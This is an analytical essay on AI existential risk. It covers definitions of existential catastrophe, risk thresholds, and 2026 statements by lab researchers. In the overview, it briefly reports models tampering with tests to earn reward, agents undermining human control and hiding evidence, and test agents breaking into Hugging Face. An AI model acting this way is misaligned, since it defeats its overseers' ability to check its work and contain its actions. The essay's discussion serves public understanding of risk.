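# Does AI pose a non-negligible existential risk, and are frontier labs' capability advances its main driver?

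## The two claims and the decisions that turn on them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or another equally permanent loss of humanity's future. People have argued about how large this risk is since the 1990s, at first mostly in online forums. The argument now centres on a handful of companies, partly because they build the most capable systems and partly because some of their researchers and executives call the danger serious.

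Two claims run through the debate, and people on both sides tend to treat them as one:

- The risk claim: AI has more than a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or control over its future.
- The driver claim: the growing capability of the systems that the leading AI companies build is the main cause of that chance.

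The risk claim is true if P, the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century, is above the threshold that separates a negligible chance from one that should change decisions. Candidate thresholds range from one in a million to one in a hundred. The driver claim, on its most natural reading, is true if s, the fraction of P that comes from the growing capability of frontier labs' systems, is more than half.

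Neither P nor s determines the other, except that if P is exactly zero, there is no risk to attribute to any cause. If P is 5% and s is one fifth, the risk claim holds but the driver claim fails, because most of the danger comes from elsewhere. If P is one in ten million and s is nine tenths, only the driver claim holds. The product P × s is roughly the most that halting the growth in capability could reduce the risk, which is one percentage point in the first example and nine in a hundred million in the second.

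### What the labs build

A frontier lab is a company that trains and deploys AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Everyone counts OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) as frontier labs, and some people also count Meta, xAI and a few Chinese companies.

The model behind a product like ChatGPT is a neural network, essentially a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Engineers start with random values instead of choosing them by hand, then feed the network an enormous body of text, one fragment at a time. The network predicts the next fragment, and software measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This stage, called pretraining, runs over trillions of fragments on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The computing power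 makes pretraining very expensive, which is a large part of why there are so few frontier labs.

In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. A human or automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry trains its agents "to get as much reward as they can". But the score is only a proxy for what the developers want. A program may pass its tests because the model fixed it or because the model tampered with the tests, and a grader that doesn't check for tampering rewards both.

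An agent is a model connected to tools. The model reads the state of a task and outputs an action, such as a web search or a command to run. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats with little supervision until the task is finished. Companies already use agents to contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* explains that a system that can browse, run code and operate software has many more ways than a chatbot to do something its makers did not anticipate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that incident was the background to what people said in the autumn.

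Capability is what a system can do when it tries or is directed to, whatever its aims. Alignment is the match between its aims and the intentions of its developers and users. For example, an agent's skill at finding security holes is a capability, and its alignment determines whether it uses that skill on the network its operator named or on a stranger's. Misuse by a criminal can cause terrible damage even if the agent is perfectly aligned. A badly misaligned agent may do almost no damage if it is too weak to achieve its aims. An existential catastrophe therefore requires capability plus another factor, such as misalignment or misuse, and much of the disagreement over the driver claim is about whether to blame the capability or the other factor.

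### How the dispute became public

For years this argument was mostly confined to specialists and only occasionally drew wider attention. The best-known occasion was 30 May 2023, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing extinction risk from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, though *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post from the same day, notes Meta's absence. The statement gives no probability and names no cause, so an executive could sign it without conceding anything about his own company's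 part in the danger.

The statements of September 2026 criticized the companies much more directly. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there for only about four months, and had done pretraining research there and at OpenAI for three years in total. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability that builds its own successors. He added that the developers themselves "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested and pointed out that he had nothing to gain from talking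 up the company's value.

Coxon's resignation thread gained its force from a reply, within hours, by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there. He wrote that Coxon was right, that he personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the figure is his own and not an official Anthropic estimate. He followed it with a qualification that spread less widely. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* carries, in the original English, the posts in which he called the risk from present models low and said that his worry was superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Together, his posts come close to affirming both claims,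 since nearly all the danger he describes lies in capability that nobody has built yet.

Other lab employees joined in, though not all of them gave numbers. In a post that Zeteo also reproduces, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but found the pace terrifying.

When the BBC asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate, he said he would not call it unreasonable, but he also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *‘Really scary’*). Hinton's own figure is 10% to 20%. He had told CNN in August that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). These statements are consistent, but they make his endorsement of Hubinger's estimate weaker than it sounded, because he was only declining to rule it out. By November he was telling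 the Guardian that he did not consider himself a doomer, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026).

Christiano's statement appeared on 9 September and is the most carefully argued of the four. He once led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's centre for AI standards. He argues that AI systems may soon do all the research that produces better AI systems, perhaps within months, perhaps only after several years. Each improvement would then yield more and better automated researchers, and six months of that could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. Meanwhile, the labs train agents to maximise reward, which he argues could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. Together, these developments would make the alignment problem harder just when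 failure would do the most harm.

Christiano estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over one year and 15% over three. He says most people could die after such a loss of control. Hubinger's estimate is for the death of everyone. Both outcomes count as existential catastrophes, but the estimates cover different events and periods, so they are not competing answers to the same question. Christiano also says that his figures express subjective belief and do not come from a model that produces stable estimates.

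The sceptics raised different objections. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, told Vennavally-Rao that the 10% figure sounded "thrown out for effect", though he thought Coxon's concerns were reasonable. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, went much further in an interview titled *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said that the agents in the July break-in did what their operators asked, and that the isolated test environments that should have contained them were "leaky and horribly designed".

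Others asked why anyone should defer to lab staff at all. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the labs believe. He sees less reason to think that those people understand how the world works outside their technical field, and says he has never seen them properly explain how a hostile superintelligence would manage to kill every human. This distinction seems right, because Coxon's account is strong evidence of what people at two companies believe but only indirect evidence of what AI will do.

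Many people also read Hubinger's post as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Axios points out that prominent researchers had been giving similar figures for years. It adds that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas most people hear it as they would the odds of a plane crash.

### Four combinations, three decisions

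Several decisions depend on which of the two claims people accept. A researcher may have a job offer from a frontier lab, a legislator may be weighing a bill to pause frontier development, and a donor may be choosing whether to fund efforts to slow AI or defences against its misuse, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A donor who accepts both claims has a reason to put slowing capability advances first, provided that donations can help do that. A legislator who accepts both has a real case for a pause, or for something like Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid the development of superintelligent AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. It still matters whether developers elsewhere would carry on. A researcher who accepts both should be very reluctant to take a job making models more capable. Safety work at the same company is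 a harder decision, and people with similar beliefs have chosen differently. Coxon left, Hubinger stayed, and Christiano joined a lab's board because he thinks developers can do a lot to reduce the risk on their own. They differ mostly on how much good one person can do on the inside, which neither claim settles.

Someone can also accept the risk claim and reject the driver claim. Scribner describes two broad paths to catastrophe, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. A person who fears the weapons, and who thinks that models already in circulation are dangerous enough, will think a pause at the frontier addresses the wrong problem. With this view, the legislator would rather regulate DNA synthesis or the publication of model parameters, the donor would fund defences, and the researcher could take the lab job with a fairly clear conscience, especially if it involves blocking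 dangerous requests. But would-be attackers need a capable model, and if the one they download next year matches what a frontier lab builds this year, the labs' advances contribute to the risk of misuse too. Some people who think they reject the driver claim may be rejecting only one sense of "main driver".

The reverse combination, a negligible risk that comes mainly from frontier capability, sounds odd, and few people defend it explicitly. Marcus comes close. He dismisses extinction in the near term, yet writes that helping OpenAI and Anthropic to grow may turn out to be among "the worst things humanity has ever done", chiefly because of the power it has concentrated in them. A researcher who agrees with him might refuse the job, and a legislator might restrain the labs, for reasons unrelated to human survival. The donor has no survival-related reason to fund either option, but that depends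 on the threshold for a negligible risk. A chance of one in a hundred thousand is negligible if the threshold is one in a thousand, but not if it is one in a million. A donor who can reduce such a chance cheaply may sensibly do so, while a legislator who would have to impose a pause on a whole industry may sensibly refuse.

LeCun rejects both claims, or comes close to it. He isn't worried about extinction, and he blames the trouble so far on bad engineering. Rejecting both also fits the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet and that it is a mistake to treat it as a separate species. If both claims are false, the researcher can treat the offer like any other job offer. A pause would delay any benefits to the legislator's constituents without making them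 safer from extinction, so the sensible course is to hold companies responsible for leaky test environments. LeCun would also warn against letting the biggest firms shape the rules to keep newcomers out, a concern that El Destape's *Está delirando* reports he ranks above extinction. The donor can drop the campaign to slow AI but may still want to pay for defences against lesser disasters. Hinton told the Guardian that within about a year he expects an AI attack that causes a worldwide blackout or brings down the global payment system for a week. He said humanity would recover from it, but it would still be well worth preventing.

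## What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, so the blackout that Hinton expects wouldn't count as one. Philosophers who accept this still disagree about what has to be lost for good: the human species, civilisation, control over the future, or most of the value the future could have held.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning whether the harm is endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways of coping with it, whereas a terminal harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so the outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its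 potential".

Some horrible events fall outside this definition. Bostrom's examples include a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. Such an event is a global catastrophe, not an existential one, if it kills a large share of humanity (10% is a common cut-off) but leaves recovery possible.

Bostrom's 2013 definition, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), refers to "premature extinction" and to the loss of potential "for desirable future development". "Premature" matters because humanity can't last forever. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that the heat death of the universe would eventually end it anyway, and that an ending so late wouldn't be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions.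 "Desirable" is harder to apply, because judging whether humanity has lost a desirable future requires first deciding what makes a future desirable.

For Toby Ord, also a philosopher, an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes three ways in which this could happen:

- Extinction leaves a world without humans.
- Unrecoverable collapse leaves survivors who can never rebuild civilisation.
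- Unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilisation standing but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

Bostrom's definition covers more than Ord's three categories. His "crunch" category includes any future in which human life continues but people never reach what he calls posthumanity, roughly a stage at which technology has taken them far beyond present human abilities. A peaceful farming society that lasted a million years without advancing would be a crunch. That society would be hard to describe as having little or no value, so it doesn't fit comfortably into any of Ord's categories.

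Greaves tries to make the idea more precise by using extinction as a benchmark. If premature extinction would be enormously bad, then an existential catastrophe is any event that is about as bad or worse, whether or not it kills everyone. Let V be the value of humanity's future and E[V] its expected value, the average over all possible futures weighted by their probability. Let C be the event in question and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. In simplified notation, C is an existential catastrophe if:

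E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

Here α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose the future's expected value is 100 units and extinction would reduce it to zero. If α is 50%, any event that reduces the expected value below 50 units is an existential catastrophe.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

These definitions describe an outcome and mostly don't specify how it happens. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways it could. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence escaping human control and killing everyone. An accumulative catastrophe is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She imagines a 2040 in which AI-driven propaganda, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment make one another worse. She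 compares the process to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a change that may be irreversible.

Both routes can end in extinction or permanent collapse, but Ord, in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. An accumulative collapse might still qualify if the final shock counts as the decisive event, though most of the damage would have happened earlier.

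A steady decline with no final shock is harder to count as an existential catastrophe. If each of twenty disruptions removed a tenth of the future's remaining expected value, none would come close to the 50% threshold in Greaves's formula, but together they would remove about 88% of the value. Greaves also considers a version that compares expected value at two times, which would count the whole decline as an existential catastrophe if the interval were long enough.

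Kasirzadeh is right that the AI debate has concentrated on sudden events, but the idea of a slow existential catastrophe is not new. Bostrom's 2002 categories include "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

Gradual routes also mean that existential risk isn't simply the worst part of global catastrophic risk. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split the probability in two:

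P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

"Catastrophe" here means a civilisation-scale disaster, and Q is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent outcome after such a disaster. If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and Q is 90%, disasters contribute 0.5 percentage points of existential risk. If there is also a 1% chance that people permanently lose control of their future without any such disaster, the total risk is 1.5%, and somebody who looks only for mass death will miss two thirds of it.

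By the same equation, evidence of a possible global catastrophe isn't enough to establish the risk claim. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone arguing for extinction has to explain why none of them would survive. Anyone arguing for permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, and a failure to rebuild within a century wouldn't prove that they never could.

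### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI-designed pandemic kills 99% of people, and the remaining 80 million or so eventually rebuild civilisation. Bostrom and Ord would both class this as a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity keeps its potential. This classification rests on the judgement that future lives matter a great deal. According to totalism, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. *The precipice* suggests that humanity could survive for billions of years, so even the welfare lost in eight billion deaths could be small compared with that sum.

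For someone who cares only about people alive today, though, the pandemic destroys about 99% of what extinction would destroy. If "value" in Greaves's formula means the value of those people's lives, the pandemic is an existential catastrophe even with α at 90%. Greaves notes that it isn't clear how bad extinction is on views that give special weight to existing people, so the benchmark may be less useful to people who hold those views.

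Timing is also a problem, because nobody would know during the pandemic that the survivors would succeed. Bostrom points out that they might lack the easily mined coal and oil that earlier societies used, though preserved technical knowledge would help. Suppose recovery seemed 40% likely and failure would leave almost nothing of value. The pandemic would then remove about 60% of the future's expected value. With α at 50%, it would count as an existential catastrophe even if the survivors later rebuilt everything.

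In another scenario, people live in comfort but can never again govern themselves, because AI systems make every important decision and nobody has a realistic way to take that power back. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as existential even if people are healthy and prosperous. The risk claim also covers it, since it includes a permanent loss of control. Bostrom's closest example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which he classes as a crunch. The scenario doesn't fit Ord's description of a dystopia with little or no value, although one could still argue that humanity has lost its potential.

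The main question is whether self-government is valuable in itself or only as a means to good lives. If only welfare matters, whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much welfare people could otherwise have had. A comfortable population confined to Earth might have a tiny fraction of the welfare of a civilisation spread across many galaxies, so a totalist could call its situation an existential catastrophe for reasons unrelated to freedom. Most people judge futures against the present, and would find it odd to class a failure to settle other galaxies with everyone's death. If the AI systems instead filled those galaxies with happy humans who had no say in anything, a totalist might see no catastrophe at all, while someone who values self-government in itself would see a very large one.

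The definitions agree more closely about a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. Bostrom imagines a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the world. Ord would call a sufficiently terrible regime an unrecoverable dystopia, and Greaves includes permanent totalitarian rule among her examples. A definition limited to extinction would exclude such a regime. Reading "existential" that narrowly is an easy enough mistake that *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that Bostrom's "terminal" doesn't mean the end of our lineage.

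Whether a permanent totalitarian regime counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how bad life under it would be. Greaves notes that even people who don't think extinction would be very bad, for example because they give strong priority to preventing suffering, are likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. A milder regime, under which most people lived tolerably, would raise the same questions as comfortable powerlessness.

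People living through a catastrophe would also find it very hard to tell whether it is permanent. In a thought experiment that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it, but only the inner circle knows that AI has made this impossible. If the public later discovers the truth, its estimate of the future's value will collapse. If Greaves's formula uses ordinary conditional probabilities, the discovery itself would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong, since the disaster happened at the takeover.

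Her preferred solution is to ask what the discovery would cause, instead of what it would reveal. Discovering that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery no longer counts as an existential catastrophe. The takeover counts as one whether or not its victims ever find out.

The hardest case may be one in which AI systems replace humans and have lives that are themselves valuable. If "extinction" means the end of *Homo sapiens*, this is an existential catastrophe by definition, and it also counts as one under the wording of the risk claim. But AI systems that people build are arguably what Bostrom calls "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would then continue. For Ord, the answer depends on whether "humanity" includes its successors. Kasirzadeh deliberately uses "humanity" instead of Bostrom's broader phrase, partly because most public discussion does, and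 adds that this isn't meant to diminish the moral significance of other sentient beings.

Greaves argues that replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the successors are intelligent and sentient (capable of experiences such as pleasure and pain). Even replacement by AI systems without sentience might not be a catastrophe if those systems created large numbers of other beings with good lives. Sienicki and Sienicki classify human extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects, and they accept that they would have to revise this classification if successors could preserve those prospects.

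The disagreement is therefore about whether it matters that the beings who inherit the future are human. Someone who thinks it doesn't matter can still object strongly to how humans are replaced, since killing eight billion unwilling people would be an atrocity even if their successors flourished. Bostrom also raises the possibility that the desirability of a future depends largon the survival of people now alive, and on that view killing them could still count as an existential catastrophe.

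### How the definition changes the answer

This table shows a hypothetical person's settled beliefs about what AI will do over the next century. The probabilities are invented, and the outcomes don't overlap, so you can add their probabilities. Each of the last four columns applies a different definition of existential catastrophe to the same beliefs.

| Outcome | Probability | No intelligent life remains | No humans remain | The future has little or no value | Humans permanently lose life, civilisation or self-government |
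|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing replaces them | 0.05% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems with valuable lives replace humans | 0.1% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | 0.1% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI makes a brutal dictatorship permanent | 0.5% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| People live in comfort but never govern themselves again | 2% | No | No | No | Yes |
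| 99% of people die and the rest rebuild | 1% | No | No | No | No |
| Total that counts as existential | | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.65% | 2.75% |

If risks below 1% are negligible, this person should accept the risk claim under the broadest definition and reject it under the other three. If the threshold is 0.1%, they should reject it only under the definition that requires the end of all intelligent life. With the same beliefs, they would answer 0.15% in a survey about human extinction and 2.75% in a survey worded as broadly as the last column.

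## When a small probability is too large to ignore

A threshold of 1% or 0.1% is arbitrary without a reason for it. Regulators have had to justify their risk thresholds for decades, because no reactor, aircraft or chemical is perfectly safe. They often start from the de minimis principle, which holds that a risk below some level is too small to be worth controlling.

### Limits for reactors, aircraft and chemicals

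The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals relative to risks people already face. For an average person near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A second goal applies the same 0.1% limit to cancer. Kadak (2008), in slides for an MIT course, puts the two goals at 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for cancer. The goals come from a policy statement that lacks the force of a regulation, but they influenced later regulatory decisions.

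The NRC's advisers also wanted a goal for damage to the reactor core, and NRC (2000) gives their intended value as 1 in 10,000 (usually measured per reactor per year of operation). That is far higher than the limits on deaths, because a damaged core might not hurt anyone outside the plant if the containment building holds.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires more severe aircraft failures to be less likely. Catastrophic failures, which would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines this as not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a given type. The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets the limit at an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

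According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from a target of fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours, down from about four. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of that total, or one per billion flight hours. The FAA generally considers a calculation insufficient by itself because its inputs are uncertain, and it also requires manufacturers to show that no single failure leads to catastrophe.

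The risk from a cancer-causing chemical is usually measured as the extra chance of cancer from a lifetime of exposure. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally accepts an extra risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 under the National Contingency Plan, its rule for cleaning up contaminated sites.

None of these limits was designed for extinction. The closest thing to a background rate for extinction is the natural risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and similar events, which Ord estimates in *The precipice* at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Humanity's survival so far fits this estimate fairly well. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 2,000 centuries. The chance of surviving that long would be about 2 in a billion if the natural risk were 1% per century, about 14% if it were 0.1%, and about 82% if it were 0.01%. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall formalized this argument in 2019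 and concluded that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 0.7% per century.

If a regulator followed the NRC's approach and capped existential risk from AI at 0.1% of Ord's estimate for natural risk, the limit would be 1 in 10 million per century. Hardly anyone in the AI debate proposes a limit that strict.

### Three marks

Most disagreement about what counts as a negligible risk concerns probabilities between one in a million and one in a hundred over a century. The table uses those two probabilities and one in the middle, assuming a population of about 8.3 billion and a risk spread evenly over the century.

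| Chance of extinction over a century | Expected deaths | Yearly risk to each person | Compared with the NRC's early-death goal | Compared with Ord's natural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,300 | 1 in 100 million | One fiftieth | One hundredth |
| One in a thousand | 8.3 million | 1 in 100,000 | 20 times | 10 times |
| One in a hundred | 83 million | 1 in 10,000 | 200 times | 100 times |

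Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, so the figure of 8,300 is not a prediction that 8,300 people will die. Extinction would either kill everyone or not happen. The figures exclude other existential catastrophes.

Extinction would kill everyone, so its probability is also each person's risk of dying from it, which can be compared with the risk from a nuclear plant. At the middle mark, every person on Earth would face 20 times the early-death risk that the NRC considers acceptable for a plant's closest neighbours, which would be hard to call negligible by the standards of nuclear regulation. At the lowest mark, each person's risk is well within the NRC's goal, and the concern comes only from the number of people exposed.

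### Weighing the risk against growth

Regulators consider both the size of a risk and what people would gain by accepting it. AI could bring very large benefits, and in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk they would justify.

In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, but each year of use also carries a small chance, δ, of killing everyone. Society should keep going as long as:

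δ × v < 10%

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the US today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. If δ is 1%, the left side is 6% and AI is worth using, but if δ is 2%, the left side is 12% and society should stop using it immediately. Jones describes both values of δ as completely made up, but they show how sensitive the answer is to δ.

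If society does go ahead, v rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. The right time to stop is when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the risk-aversion parameter, γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, so v rises slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk.

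In a second model, society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking for each of three benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
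| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth, because people are already near the limit of the well-being that wealth can provide. Longer lives justify much more risk, because that limit doesn't apply when added years of life offset the risk of losing years. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

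Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If γ is 3 and AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't extend lives, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because so many future people would benefit from living longer. That result seems to me more a reason to doubt the setup than to accept a risk that high.

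Both models consider only a choice between using AI now and never using it. If ten years of safety research could reduce the risk from 4% to 1%, society might do better to wait, even if 4% is acceptable in the model. Jones acknowledges this, and *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an extension of his work posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that the case for accepting high risks weakens when society can pause or can grow without AI. His models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they should use lower limits.

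### Weighing the risk against spending

Every limit in the table above is higher than one in a hundred, so a risk of one in a thousand wouldn't justify giving up AI under those assumptions. It could still justify spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and asks what share of GDP should go towards making it safer.

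US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. The baseline assumptions are that there is a one-time risk of 1% after ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones notes that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

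These assumptions are very uncertain, so he also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from zero to 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In a third, it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or because money did little to reduce it.

With the other baseline values unchanged, a 0.1% risk justifies no spending, but that result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. At $10 million per life, eliminating a one-in-a-thousand risk would be worth $10,000 per person, and eliminating a one-in-a-million risk would be worth $10. Across about 340 million Americans, $10 each comes to $3.4 billion, so a safety programme that reliably eliminated a one-in-a-million risk for $1 billion would be a good investment.

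None of the spending figures so far gives any weight to future generations. In a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should set policy this way. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. A prominent argument from the value of the far future implies that they should do so even if it requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and a democratic government can't act on that.

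### Pascal's mugging

Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. You are almost certain he's lying. But however unlikely you think it is that he's honest, he can promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Bostrom told a version of this story in 2009 and called it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Most people think it would be absurd to hand over the wallet. If expected value leads to absurd conclusions here, perhaps it shouldn't decide what we do about a tiny chance of extinction.

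In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) takes this worry seriously even though he thinks the AI risk is large. With a world population of 8 billion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths. Including a conservative estimate of 10 million billion future people raises the figure to 10 billion. With the largest estimates of the future population, even a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ can give trillions of expected deaths. Häggström believes that crossing a street has a greater than 1 in 10³⁰ chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, so anyone who took such calculations literally could never leave the house.

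One solution is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, and such a man doesn't worry about it. But whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on how people divide it up. A 1% risk over a century is about 1 in 10,000 per year and far less per day. Someone who looked at one day at a time could ignore a danger that was almost certain to kill them eventually. A sensible cut-off therefore has to apply to the total risk over a policy's whole duration.

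Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas identify a deeper difficulty in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024). They show that discounting small probabilities has unattractive consequences, but so do the alternatives. Suppose you have a guaranteed good outcome and can repeatedly trade it for one that is vastly better but 1% less likely. Each trade looks attractive, but after about 1,400 of them you have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting anything. If you accept every trade, you are in much the same position as someone who pays the mugger. If you refuse at some point, you let a slight drop in probability outweigh a gain of any size. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

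The AI debate doesn't require a solution to this paradox unless the risk is very small. At one in a million, the objection still has some force, because the total risk is below Buffon's cut-off and the case for drastic action depends on counting very large numbers of future people. At one in a thousand, it has none. The total risk is ten times Buffon's cut-off, which is already high, and 8.3 million expected deaths among people alive today are a strong reason to act without counting anyone in the far future. At one in a hundred, nobody would call it Pascalian to refuse a flight with the same chance of crashing.

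The objection can still apply to one person's decision. Even if the total risk is 5%, a single donor might change it by only one part in a billion. Voters are in a similar position, and most people don't conclude that voting is irrational. But a donor who refuses to act on tiny probabilities can accept that AI poses a non-negligible existential risk and still prefer a charity with more certain results.

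### Who may take the risk

Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close family members as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap to save five minutes. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump has a 1% chance of ending in a crash that kills everyone in the car.

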